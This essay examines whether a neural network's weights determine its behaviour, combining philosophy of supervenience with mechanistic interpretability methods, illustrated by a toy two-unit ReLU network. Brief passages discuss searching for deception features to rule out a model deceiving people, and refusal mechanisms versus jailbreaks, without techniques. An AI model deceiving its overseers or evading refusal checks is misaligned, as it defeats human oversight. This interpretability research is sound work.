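# Whether weights and activations determine what a neural network does

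## Weights, activations, behaviour and supervenience

A neural network is a computer program whose outputs depend far more on a large collection of numbers that training has adjusted than on rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers with a copy of a network can read all of these numbers, run the network on any input, and read every intermediate value it computes. Usually they still cannot explain, in terms a person could follow, why the network answers as it does. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that works on this problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and describes it as studying a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour, with the aim of evaluating, predicting and controlling that behaviour.

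A neural network computes its outputs from its numbers and its input by arithmetic alone, so what it does cannot differ unless something in that arithmetic differs. Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience and distinguish many varieties of it. The hope of predicting a network's behaviour rests partly on this dependence. But the dependence alone does not imply that a researcher who has found the mechanism behind some behaviour can say how the network will behave on every input, although this may be true of a particular network. Explaining why requires exact definitions of "weights", "activations", "behaviour" and "supervenience".

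### A network as a function of its weights and its input

A simple neural network can take a single number x, pass it through one row of hidden units, and return a single number. Each hidden unit multiplies x by one number, adds another, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the result. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2024), which draw on Simon Prince's textbook *Understanding Deep Learning*, give the first unit as h1 = a[θ10 + θ11·x], where a is the non-linear function and training sets the values of θ10 and θ11. A common choice for a is ReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and returns zero otherwise. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values.

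In this report, "weights" means all the numbers that training fixes and that, together with the architecture, define the function the network computes. Textbooks such as Pirim's *Shallow Neural Networks* call only the multipliers "weights" and call the added numbers "biases", but "weights" covers both here because the distinction doesn't affect the question. The architecture specifies which units the network has, how they connect and which non-linear functions they apply. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes while processing a particular input.

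Weights stay the same from one input to the next, whereas activations generally change. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) write the network as a function f from a list of input numbers to a list of output numbers, and the activations at layer i as h_i(x), a function of the input x. Anyone who has the architecture, the weights and the input can therefore compute every activation, so a record of the activations saves work but adds no independent information.

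The reverse does not hold, because a record of activations may be consistent with more than one set of weights. Most interpretability methods need to run the network or inspect its internal states. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) instead gives a language model a text listing of a network's weights and no way to run the network. It compares this task to reading a program rather than observing a computation. A program's text covers inputs that nobody has tried, which a log of one execution does not.

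Practical networks are much larger than a row of hidden units, but the same description applies. The language models behind chatbots are mostly transformers, which process text as a sequence of short chunks called tokens. Their components include single units (neurons), layers of neurons, and attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe all such networks as deterministic functions. They stress that this makes the subject unusual among the empirical sciences, because the investigator starts with the weights and architecture and can compute the output for any input.

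Their claim concerns the model and not the software around it. A language model, as they define it, returns a probability distribution over the next token. A surrounding system then draws a token from that distribution, and it may also call tools or combine several models. Two people who type the same question into the same chatbot can get different answers because the draw came out differently, although the network returned the same distribution both times. "Behaviour" in what follows means what the network itself outputs, so the random draw does not count as a difference in behaviour. (Small numerical variations between runs on real hardware are a separate complication.)

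### Behaviour on one input, on tested inputs and on all inputs

A claim about what a network "does" may concern its output on one input, its outputs on a set of tested inputs, or its outputs on every input it could receive. A very small network is enough to show how these claims differ.

Suppose the network has two hidden units, h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(x − 10), and its output is h1 + c·h2, where c is a weight. Two versions of this network differ only in c, which is 0 in one and −2 in the other.

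| Input x | h1 | h2 | Output with c = 0 | Output with c = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 15 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

For every x from 0 to 10, the networks have the same hidden activations and the same output. Above 10 their outputs differ. At x = 15, the network with c = −2 returns 5 and the other returns 15. ESIEE's *Neural Networks* explains that a ReLU network's function is linear within a region of inputs and can change slope only where a hidden unit switches on or off. Here h2 switches on at 10. Up to that point h2 is zero, so c has no effect on the output. Above 10, the network with c = −2 computes x − 2(x − 10), which is 20 − x, so its output falls as fast as it rose before.

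Suppose a researcher tests inputs between 0 and 10 and records all the activations. The record supports the claim that the network returns its input unchanged. If c = 0, the claim is true of every input from zero up, but if c = −2, it fails for inputs just above 10. More tests in the same range would not distinguish these networks, even with perfect measurement, because every value of c produces the same record.

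In the table, the hidden activations also agree at 12, 15 and 20, where the outputs differ. So even a complete record of the hidden activations on all inputs would not be enough to determine the output without knowing c. The weights do determine the output, and in a network this small, looking at c is enough to tell what it will be. In a network with billions of weights, the weights also determine the output on an untested input, but nobody can tell what it is just by looking at them. Someone can find out by running the network on that input, but that means testing it.

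### What supervenience means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) summarises the core idea in the slogan that there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference, where A and B are sets of properties. If A supervenes on B, called the base, then two things exactly alike in their B-properties must also be alike in their A-properties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* treats determination as the same relation in the other direction, so if A supervenes on B, B determines A.

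The word "cannot" matters because a supervenience claim is stronger than the observation that two things happen to vary together. How strong the "cannot" is depends on the case. The electrical and thermal conductivity of metals vary together because of a law of nature, and they might not in a world with other laws. The connection is stronger for a neural network in the mathematical sense. Its output is the value of a function, so once the architecture, weights and input are fixed, a different output would be an arithmetic error.

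Supervenience also need not hold in both directions. Although behaviour supervenes on the weights and the architecture, the weights do not supervene on behaviour, because different weights can produce the same outputs. For example, replacing h1 in the small network with ReLU(2x) and halving its outgoing weight changes the weights but leaves every output the same.

The slogan is precise only once we specify what kind of things are being compared and where they are. Philosophers state the options using possible worlds, each of which is a complete way things might have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Appendix* lists more than a dozen definitions of supervenience, three of which matter for networks.

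A-properties **globally supervene** on B-properties if any two worlds with the same overall pattern of B-properties also have the same overall pattern of A-properties. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the example of a dollar bill. Whether a piece of paper is a dollar depends on who printed it and where, so a counterfeit can match a real bill in every mark of ink. But if two worlds matched in all the facts about paper and printers, the same pieces of paper would be dollars in both.

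**Strong individual supervenience** holds when any two individuals alike in B are also alike in A, whether they are in the same possible world or different ones. The Stanford encyclopedia gives the example of a forger who copies El Greco's *View of Toledo* molecule for molecule. The forgery is worth less than the original, but it must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes, as must any such copy in any other world.

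**Weak individual supervenience** compares individuals only within a single world. If two people in the same world have asserted exactly the same propositions, either both have asserted something true or neither has. But if two people in different worlds both assert only that it is raining, and it is raining in just one of those worlds, only one of them has asserted something true.

All three definitions require an exact match. The Internet encyclopedia gives the example of two people in different worlds who match physically except that one is wearing aftershave. Strong supervenience permits one to be conscious and the other not. Nobody believes that aftershave makes this difference, but the belief that nearly alike things behave nearly alike needs some support other than supervenience. Likewise, a researcher can't infer from the supervenience of behaviour on weights and architecture how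 similarly two networks with almost matching weights will behave, or what one network will do when the researcher knows almost everything about it.

The dollar bill and the painting also differ in a way that philosophers describe with the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". A thing has an intrinsic property, such as mass, purely because of how the thing itself is. An extrinsic property depends at least partly on something else, as an object's weight depends on the planet it is on and being an uncle depends on having a niece or nephew. The philosopher David Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002), distinguishes the two by considering perfect duplicates, which share all their intrinsic properties but differ in their extrinsic ones when their surroundings differ.

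Many writers use "relational" for the second kind. An objection in the encyclopedia is that having longer legs than arms is a relational property that seems to concern only the person who has it. The objection is fair, but it can be met by using "relational" narrowly, to mean dependent on what surrounds the thing. In this sense, the authorship of a canvas is relational, while the colours on it are intrinsic.

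### A running network as a world

The definitions of supervenience refer to worlds and individuals and were not written with neural networks in mind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the term to neural networks. They suggest that a network's properties "supervene" on low-level mathematical facts about it, and add that those facts define the network entirely. Their claim is about the network as a whole. To work out what follows for its parts, we have to stipulate what in a network corresponds to a world and what to an individual.

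We can treat a running network as a world made up of an architecture, a set of weights, one input and all the resulting activations. The network's components are the individuals in that world. The network with c = −2 running on x = 4 is then one world, and the same network running on x = 15 is another. Testing a network on a thousand inputs means examining a thousand worlds that share their weights, and a claim about all inputs is a claim about every world with those weights.

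On this reading, global supervenience holds for networks, because two runs with the same architecture, weights and input have the same activations and output.

Components are less simple. A component's intrinsic properties are the weights inside it and the activation it holds during the run. Its relational properties include where its inputs come from and what the rest of the network does with its output. At x = 15, h2 has the same inner weights, 1 and −10, and the same activation, 5, in both versions of the small network, so the two are duplicates by Lewis's test. Yet h2 adds nothing to the output in one network and subtracts 10 in the other. Its contribution therefore does not supervene, in the strong individual form, on its intrinsic properties. It does supervene globally, since the two runs differ in c.

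One could reasonably count c as part of h2, and the two units would then not be duplicates. Hadad and colleagues note that what counts as a node or a connection depends partly on the architecture and partly on how finely the researcher chooses to divide the network. In a deeper network, though, the enlarged component would feed into further layers, and its effect on the final output would also depend on their weights. The only way to make sure that nothing outside the component matters is to include the whole network in it.

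Strong individual supervenience entails global supervenience. The reverse inference requires further premises, including principles about how duplicates of things could recombine in new surroundings.

### From the whole low-level state to a mechanism

Researchers who look for mechanisms usually study a circuit rather than the whole network. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that they think produces a given behaviour. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives the example of a circuit that helps a language model complete a sentence with the right name. When a text says that John and Mary went shopping and breaks off as John hands milk to somebody, the circuit lets the model supply "Mary" rather than "John". Nanda concedes that "circuit" is a fuzzy term.

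Hadad and colleagues define a circuit more formally, as a subgraph of the graph formed by the network's components and connections. The circuit's function is computed by running its components as usual while holding everything outside it at constant values, often zero or an average. The closer that function is to the full network's over a stated set of inputs, the more faithful the circuit is.

A mechanistic explanation goes further than a circuit. It explains a behaviour in terms of the parts that produce it and how they interact. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require such an explanation to lead from cause to effect without gaps.

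The whole low-level state fixes behaviour, but it takes three more steps to reach the claim a researcher would like to make, that a particular mechanism fixes behaviour on all inputs.

Supervenience covers the complete set of weights, but a circuit leaves most of them out, so the argument needs a further assumption to get from the whole network to a part. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) identifies the assumption that mechanistic interpretability relies on, which is that an algorithm simpler than the full network can explain its behaviour and that a sparse subset of the network carries out that algorithm. Nanda reports that a surprising number of behaviours do depend mainly on a few components, but that many do not, and that even when they do, nearly every part of the model contributes a little.

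In the small network, a circuit consisting of h1 alone, with h2 held at zero, returns x for every non-negative input. When c = 0, the full network does the same. When c = −2, the circuit's output differs from the full network's by 10 at x = 15, although h1 has not changed.

Researchers usually judge a circuit on a test set, so extending the result to all inputs requires a further inference. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes the common workflow, in which researchers prepare a dataset to represent a task, score the connections, and keep the smallest set of top-ranked ones that reaches a target level of faithfulness, generally 80 per cent or more, on held-out examples. Reaching the target is evidence about how the circuit performs on those examples and, if they are typical, on others like them. Hadad and colleagues warn that a match on a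 finite set of points can break under small changes to the input. *Certified Circuits* (2026) raises a separate concern, that a method may find a different circuit when the dataset changes.

A stricter standard of faithfulness does not remove the difficulty. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation's outputs match the model's, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate stages also match the model's activations. They define both over a distribution of data. For inputs from 0 to 10, the explanation that h1 carries the input and h2 stays at zero meets the stricter standard perfectly in both versions of the small network.

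The remaining step is from low-level facts, such as the values of the weights, to a description of them, such as "This circuit finds the name that has occurred only once." Someone chose that description, and it leaves things out. It is not clear what would make such a description the right one. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field does not yet have a shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) includes a table of intuitive meanings and formal definitions for its terms. "Circuit" has both. "Mechanistic explanation" has the intuitive meaning of an algorithm in symbols that people can understand and that explains the model's computation, but its formal definition is listed as "N/A".

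Researchers make some of their choices about how to describe a network before they write the description. The experiments in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) keep the trained weights fixed and vary which graph the researcher extracts from them. As the title states, claims about circuits depend on that choice.

Even the small network with c = −2 can be described in more than one way. "Take the input and subtract twice its excess over ten" follows the two units step by step, while "Rise to ten, then fall at the same rate" mentions neither unit. Both descriptions give the same output for every non-negative input, so comparing outputs on those inputs could not decide between them. Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's stricter standard, the first description would be better because it follows the units.

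## The view that the weights settle everything a network will do

Researchers can read the exact value of every weight and activation in a neural network, and they can rerun a computation with any one of those values changed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to a biologist who knew the structure of every relevant molecule in the body and the reactions in every cell.

This access supports an optimistic view of interpretability. Since the weights and architecture fix every output, researchers already have all the facts that the network's behavior depends on, but they don't know everything that follows from those facts. Similarly, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but nobody knows whether White can. On the optimistic view, predicting a network means working out the consequences of known facts, and researchers should be able to work out more of them with more effort.

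### Explanations inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this view on philosophical grounds. They hold that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract rather than invent. They argue that a network can generalise, or do well on data outside its training set, only by exploiting regularities in the data. Anything regular can be described more briefly than by listing its instances. For an idealised pendulum, an equation and a starting state can replace an endless table of positions. So a network that generalises should also have a description shorter than a list of its answers, in terms of what it represents and what it computes from those representations.

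They support this with the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if the theories were not roughly true. They first argue that a network's success on new data would be a miracle if its internal representations corresponded to nothing in the world. They then apply the argument to the researcher's explanation of the network. If the explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and the activations respond to interventions as representations should, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation did not approximately match what the network does.

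The strength of the second application depends on how varied the inputs behind it are. In the small network described earlier, with hidden units h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(x − 10) and output h1 + c·h2, no input from 0 to 10 switches h2 on. The explanation that h2 stays at zero therefore succeeds on those inputs whatever c is, and its success requires no miracle. Interventions would help, since forcing h2 to 5 while x is 4 would reveal c. But a researcher would have to think of forcing a unit that has never been active, and a large network has a great many combinations of values to force.

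The complete trace of a network's computation on an input is also an explanation, and it needs no such argument. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the straightforward explanation. With c = −2 and x = 15, the small network computes h1 = ReLU(15) = 15, h2 = ReLU(5) = 5, and the output 15 − 2·5 = 5. Each step follows by arithmetic from the weights and the steps before it, so the trace is a formal proof that f(15) = 5. A language model's distribution over the next token has the same kind of proof, but it is vastly longer.

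The trace is accurate, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it is not typically a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating and does not mention the concepts the network has learned. They connect understanding with compression but add that compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document and no easier to understand.

The trace has a worse defect for predicting behaviour, which is that writing it out means running the network, and that already produces the output the trace was supposed to explain. It also covers only one input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect a good explanation to grow more slowly than the number of weights and not to grow at all with the number of inputs. The small network's output is x up to 10 and 20 − x above it. This explanation meets at least the second condition, since it covers every non-negative input, and anyone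 can derive it from the weights. The optimistic view requires a comparable explanation for networks with billions of weights.

### The hope of listing every feature

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard, proposed a way to make claims about everything a network might do. The researchers wanted grounds for confidence that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people, and they thought a complete list of the model's features would be a powerful tool for this. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of its activations. In an image classifier, one feature might be the presence of a dog's snout. With a complete list, researchers could make statements that begin "for every feature in this network", which the paper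 describes as universally quantifying over the basic units of the network's computation. Elhage and colleagues hoped this would also expose dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

Neurons often don't match features one to one, so a list of neurons may not be a list of features. Elhage and colleagues showed why, using toy networks that compress a set of features into fewer numbers and then try to recover them. Given five features and two numbers, a network keeps only the two most important features if all five are usually present. If each is usually absent, the network can store more than two by giving them overlapping directions. An active feature then also produces a weak signal for the features it overlaps with, but a ReLU can filter out much of that signal. This arrangement, called superposition, can make a single neuron respond to several unrelated features.

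Elhage and colleagues also noticed that a complete list of features would not be enough. A network that models the world well will represent deception, since deception is part of the world, so looking for a network with no deception feature would be a mistake. They suggested aiming for subtler claims, such as that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. But such a claim concerns the connections between features as well as the features themselves, and to hold for all inputs it must cover connections that no tested input has activated.

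By 2025 the lists of features were very long but still incomplete. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extracted up to 30 million features from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic. When they used these features to reconstruct the outputs of the model's layers of neurons, the normalised error was 21.7 per cent. They call the missing part "dark matter" and attribute it partly to having too few features to cover every concept the model might represent. In one case the model refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malware. Almost everything they found at the scrambled words was unexplained error, so they couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. The prompt was unusual, but a claim about all inputs has to cover unusual prompts too.

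A longer list may not solve the problem. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve. They found none, and the features seemed to become more specific as they extracted more. If the features depend on how many the researcher extracts, "all the features" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a level of detail.

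Anthropic's researchers still hope to read a network like a computer program. In 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* called this an "ambitious hope" for the field and identified the weights as the most natural place to look for a description that holds in every context, because a weight gives the direct effect of one unit on another whatever the input is. The difficulty, again, is that each unit is a neuron that contributes to several features.

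### Splitting the weights into parts that sum to the original

One response is to divide up the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, it makes sense to look for them there. Methods based on activations can show what was active on a given input and what effect it had, but they have not produced a standard way to divide the network itself into a small set of reusable mechanisms.

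Braun and colleagues introduced the first version of this approach, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They treat all the network's weights as one vector θ and look for vectors P1, P2, and so on, called parameter components, that add up to θ. A component can include a share of any weight, so it need not match a neuron or an attention head. For each input, the method scores the components by how much they contribute, adds up the top few, and runs the network with that sum in place of its weights. Training adjusts the components so that this reduced network gives nearly the same output as the original, while a penalty keeps each component simple.

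In the small network with c = −2, one parameter component could contain the weights of h1 and another those of h2, with zeros everywhere else. The first component is enough when x = 4, but both are necessary when x = 15.

Braun and colleagues point out that parameter components could add up to the original weights and still have nothing to do with the network's mechanisms. Later versions therefore require that any combination of the components an input doesn't need can be removed, fully or partly, without changing the output. Suppose we split the weights of h2 again, putting the −10 in one parameter component and the other two weights in another. At x = 4, removing both components leaves the output at 4, so neither seems to be needed. But removing only the −10 switches h2 on, and the output becomes 4 − 2·4 = −4. This split therefore separates weights that work together, which a test that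 only removed both components at once would miss.

A large network has too many combinations to check them all, so *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) samples them at random. It also builds parameter components from rank-one matrices and trains a function to estimate which matrices matter for each input. According to *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), each matrix measures how far the incoming activations x point along a direction v and writes that amount along another direction u. If g is the matrix's estimated importance, its contribution is g·(v·x)·u.

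Researchers can check these methods on toy models whose mechanisms they know in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that parameter decomposition recovers known mechanisms in toy models, even when they are spread across neurons, attention heads or layers, or work on features in superposition. Researchers have also used it to find induction heads in a small transformer, which are attention heads that continue a repeated phrase. If "Aunt Sally" occurred earlier in a text, they help the model supply "Sally" after the next "Aunt".

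Bushnaq and colleagues, several of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire, then applied a new version to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. The model is tiny by commercial standards, but it was trained on ordinary text. Their method searches for the removals that do the most damage to the output, instead of removing pieces at random. They report that the resulting pieces are highly interpretable. For example, two pieces in an attention layer together detect "it" followed by certain forms of verbs such as "to be". They also traced how pieces interact when the model chooses a gendered possessive pronoun or closes a bracket. As a proof of concept, they edited the weights by hand, which changed how the model predicts emotions in a predictable way.

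They compared their pieces with those found by transcoders, which are sets of simpler units trained to imitate a network's layers. Under standard training, their method better balanced using few pieces with reproducing the model's output. It was also less prone to split one feature into many narrower ones. These are good signs, but a method can divide up a model well on ordinary text without letting us predict what the model will do on every input.

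Requiring the pieces to sum to the original weights is an advantage over looking for a circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues add a remainder for whatever the other pieces leave out, so the full set accounts for every weight and computes the original function on every input. But the full set is no shorter than the network. The account is short because they also claim that a few pieces are enough for each input, and the method learns which ones from the inputs in its dataset. It searches for the worst choice of pieces to remove, but it doesn't search for the worst input.

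If we applied such a method to the small network using only inputs from 0 to 10, it could put the weights of h2 in a piece that no input needs, and this would be correct for every input in the dataset. Someone inspecting that piece would still find the −2 but would have to realise that it might matter, which is much harder when thousands of pieces interact.

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network uses different mechanisms on different inputs, since otherwise there would be nothing to separate. They also remark that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist at all outside toy models. They expect short accounts of what the network does on single inputs to combine into an account of the whole algorithm, and they see their results as a step towards that.

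### One graph for each prompt, one set of weights for all

Circuit tracing starts by replacing part of the network with a substitute. Ameisen and colleagues train a type of transcoder to imitate the outputs of the model's layers of neurons, with only a few features active at a time, and then put it in place of those layers. For an 18-layer research model, the version with the substitute agreed with the original about the most likely next token on 50 per cent of a varied set of prompts. This was a fairly demanding test, because the set included only prompts where the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident.

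To study a single prompt, they correct the substitute. They add back the exact error it makes at each layer, and they hold the attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on the others, at their original values. The corrected version then matches the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt. They use it to draw an attribution graph, in which most nodes are active features and an arrow from one feature to another shows how much the first directly contributed to the second.

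For the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph shows several parallel paths. One combines the final digits, 6 and 9, to get a result ending in 5, while others estimate the answer's size. Together they produce 95. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the features for the final digit 6, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. When they reversed the features for 9, the model should have answered 92 by the same reasoning, but it answered 91. The graph therefore captures much, but not all, of how the model adds these numbers.

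An attribution graph describes one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected substitute to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Even on the prompt it was built for, the substitute can respond differently from the original network when they alter its activations. One layer later, the effects of these changes in the two networks were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean that they pointed in exactly the same direction), but the differences grew over later layers.

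The substitute also has weights that don't depend on the prompt. Each feature writes a vector into the residual stream, the running total of activations that every layer adds to, and later features read from it. The "virtual weight" from feature s to feature t is the inner product of what s writes and what t reads. Multiplying this weight by the activation of s gives the direct influence of s on t. These weights seem to provide the single set of connections for all inputs that the optimistic view requires.

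Most of these connections are hard to interpret because of interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions, so their vectors must overlap. If one feature writes (0.8, 0.6) and another reads along (1, 0), the virtual weight between them is 0.8. If the first is active only in recipes and the second only in computer code, this connection never affects the output on ordinary text, yet it looks as important as any other connection of 0.8. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature for saying the name of a game, many had no clear relation to games.

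They partly remedy this by adjusting each virtual weight V according to how often the two features are active together. If a_s and a_t are the activations of the two features and E is the average over a large body of text, the adjusted weight is V·E[a_s·a_t] / E[a_t]. Many more of the game feature's strongest connections then made sense. But Ameisen and colleagues found that the adjustment also made some tiny virtual weights strong, which suggests that it does more than remove interference. It also handles inhibition badly, because a feature that reliably keeps another switched off is rarely active at the same time as that feature.

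The adjustment also makes the result depend on the data, which is a problem for anyone interested in all inputs. If we apply it to the connection from h2 to the output in the small network, using inputs from 0 to 10, the adjusted weight is zero whether c is 0 or −2. The formula discards the weight that determines what happens above 10. Similarly, interference that is harmless on ordinary text might matter on strange text, and we cannot tell from the adjusted weights whether it does.

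Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call interference a central issue in moving from explaining single examples to analyzing the whole network. They say avoiding it was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. So they focused on single prompts partly because the weights are hard to read.

Global weights worked best where the researchers could list every input, which nobody can do for all the texts a language model might receive. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable. For instance, features for results ending in 5 received input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. The researchers also plotted exactly when each feature was active across all 10,000 sums, and so corrected mistakes they had made when judging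 from ordinary text. They had mistaken a feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 for one that responds to any sum ending in 5.

Virtual weights also leave out influence that passes through attention, and they belong to the substitute rather than the original network. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a transcoder could reproduce the original's activations perfectly on its training data and still compute a different function on other data. The optimistic view relies on the fact that a network's own weights determine its behaviour, but the substitute's weights determine only what the substitute does.

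As the optimistic view holds, the complete specification of a network fixes its output on every input. But that specification is the network itself, and the fact that it determines the output doesn't show that a shorter description would. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say explicitly that interpretability needs the further assumption that people can understand most or all of what is important to the behaviour of such systems. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, offer it as a conjecture, and leave the arguments for and against it to future work.

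## The view that determination does not supply an explanation

Someone can accept that a network's weights and architecture determine its behaviour on every input and still doubt that this helps explain the behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that a supervenience claim, taken alone, only states that a pattern holds, without explaining why it holds or specifying what sort of dependence underlies it.

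One property can supervene on another without depending on it at all. For any property F, being F supervenes on being not-F, because two things can't differ in one without differing in the other. So being married supervenes on being unmarried, although being unmarried doesn't make anyone married. Impossible properties supervene on every property. For example, nothing is both a kangaroo and not a kangaroo, so no two things differ in this respect, whether or not they differ in some other property, such as being dusty.

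We can construct a similar case for a network. Suppose we list its weights with the sign of each one reversed. Two networks with the same architecture and the same list must have the same weights, so their behaviour supervenes on the list just as it does on the weights. But the network computes with the weights, not the list. Its behaviour would also supervene on an encrypted copy of the weights, and nobody would look there for an explanation.

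Philosophers therefore tend to ask why supervenience holds. The Stanford encyclopedia cites Terence Horgan, among others, on this demand, and credits William Lycan with the word "superdupervenience" for supervenience that someone can explain. Sometimes the explanation is easy. Two things can't differ in whether they are water without differing in whether they are H2O, because being water and being H2O are the same property. A claim that moral properties supervene on non-moral ones is harder to accept if the person making it can't say why they do.

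The full trace of a network's computation explains its numerical output. But people usually want to understand behaviour they describe in other terms, such as a chatbot refusing one request and agreeing to another. Nothing in the trace is labelled as a refusal, so we would still need to connect the numbers to the behaviour we asked about.

Claims about all inputs raise a further problem. General facts supervene on particular facts, since two worlds can't differ in whether all swans are white without differing in some particular swan. But Bertrand Russell, quoted in the Stanford encyclopedia, pointed out that no number of particular facts entails a general one. A list of a network's outputs therefore entails nothing about all inputs unless we add that the list is complete. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum text length has finitely many possible inputs, so a complete list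 could exist in principle, but it would be far too long for anyone to make.

### What an experiment on a network can support

Some critics accept individual mechanistic findings, but only for the inputs and interventions that researchers have tested. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) develops this position using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal claims. Its three levels are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next.

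The main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. Let h be the activations at some layer and y be whether the model refuses. An associational claim is that h helps to predict y, or p(y | h) ≠ p(y). Researchers can test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict y from h. If the probe works, the layer carries information about refusal. But the model may not use that information. An earlier layer might represent something else that affects both h and y.

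To support an interventional claim, researchers replace a layer's activations h with a chosen value h̃ and compare p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the original p(y). The "do" means that they set the value rather than observed it. If the model then refuses more often, they have shown that changing this layer affects refusal on the prompts they tested. They have not shown that this is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the same change would work against a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's refusals.

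A counterfactual claim is about a particular case. If a model has complied with a harmful prompt, for example, one such claim is that a specific change to h would have made it refuse that prompt. The claim covers one pass through the network, and extending it to other prompts requires a model of how the relevant variables interact.

Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for the simplest ones. A researcher can rerun a deterministic network on the same prompt with one activation changed and see what it would have done, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it at once. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to verify. To find out whether the model would have complied if it hadn't recognised a request as harmful, we need to know which change to the activations removes that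 recognition and what to hold fixed while making it. One of the open questions Joshi and colleagues list is when activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, gives the right counterfactual answer.

Patching can also mislead researchers about which parts matter. Suppose that two components each output 1 when a request looks dangerous, and that the model refuses if their sum is at least 1. Switching on either component is enough to cause a refusal, which makes each look like the mechanism. But if both are on, switching off just one changes nothing, which makes each look irrelevant. Joshi and colleagues endorse testing in both directions for this reason, but add that even this would not rule out other pathways that could produce the behaviour.

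Sometimes several explanations fit all the evidence. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a nearby magnet. In the two-unit network from earlier, every value of c fits the tests between 0 and 10. The problem also affects sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features. Several sets of features may reconstruct the activations about equally well, and a number that represents speech in one set may mix speech and music in another. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, it is impossible to tell which one a feature represents, but adding examples that vary one without the other can help.

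Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the experiments justified. Their pilot study graded claims largely by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use loosely. They attribute the result to the field's unsettled vocabulary and not to unreliable findings, so it does not show that half of the claims are false.

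One might reply that none of this matters if the methods work. Researchers have used directions in activation space to make models refuse, and concepts extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters improve. Nanda and others have proposed judging methods by their success on measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal. Joshi and colleagues respond that success on such a task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the task but fail on the larger goal. I think this is right about evidence, but it leaves open how often such failures happen. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated their framework by predicting failures in advance.

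### Complete mechanisms and sketches

The new mechanists, philosophers of science who study mechanistic explanations in fields such as biology and neuroscience, have a related way of describing what a partial account lacks. Rabiza (2026) applies their approach to deep networks in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI). Rabiza cites the philosopher Carl Craver's strict standard, under which a complete explanation includes every causally relevant part and operation, without gaps or placeholders. An account that deliberately omits some structural details is a "mechanism sketch".

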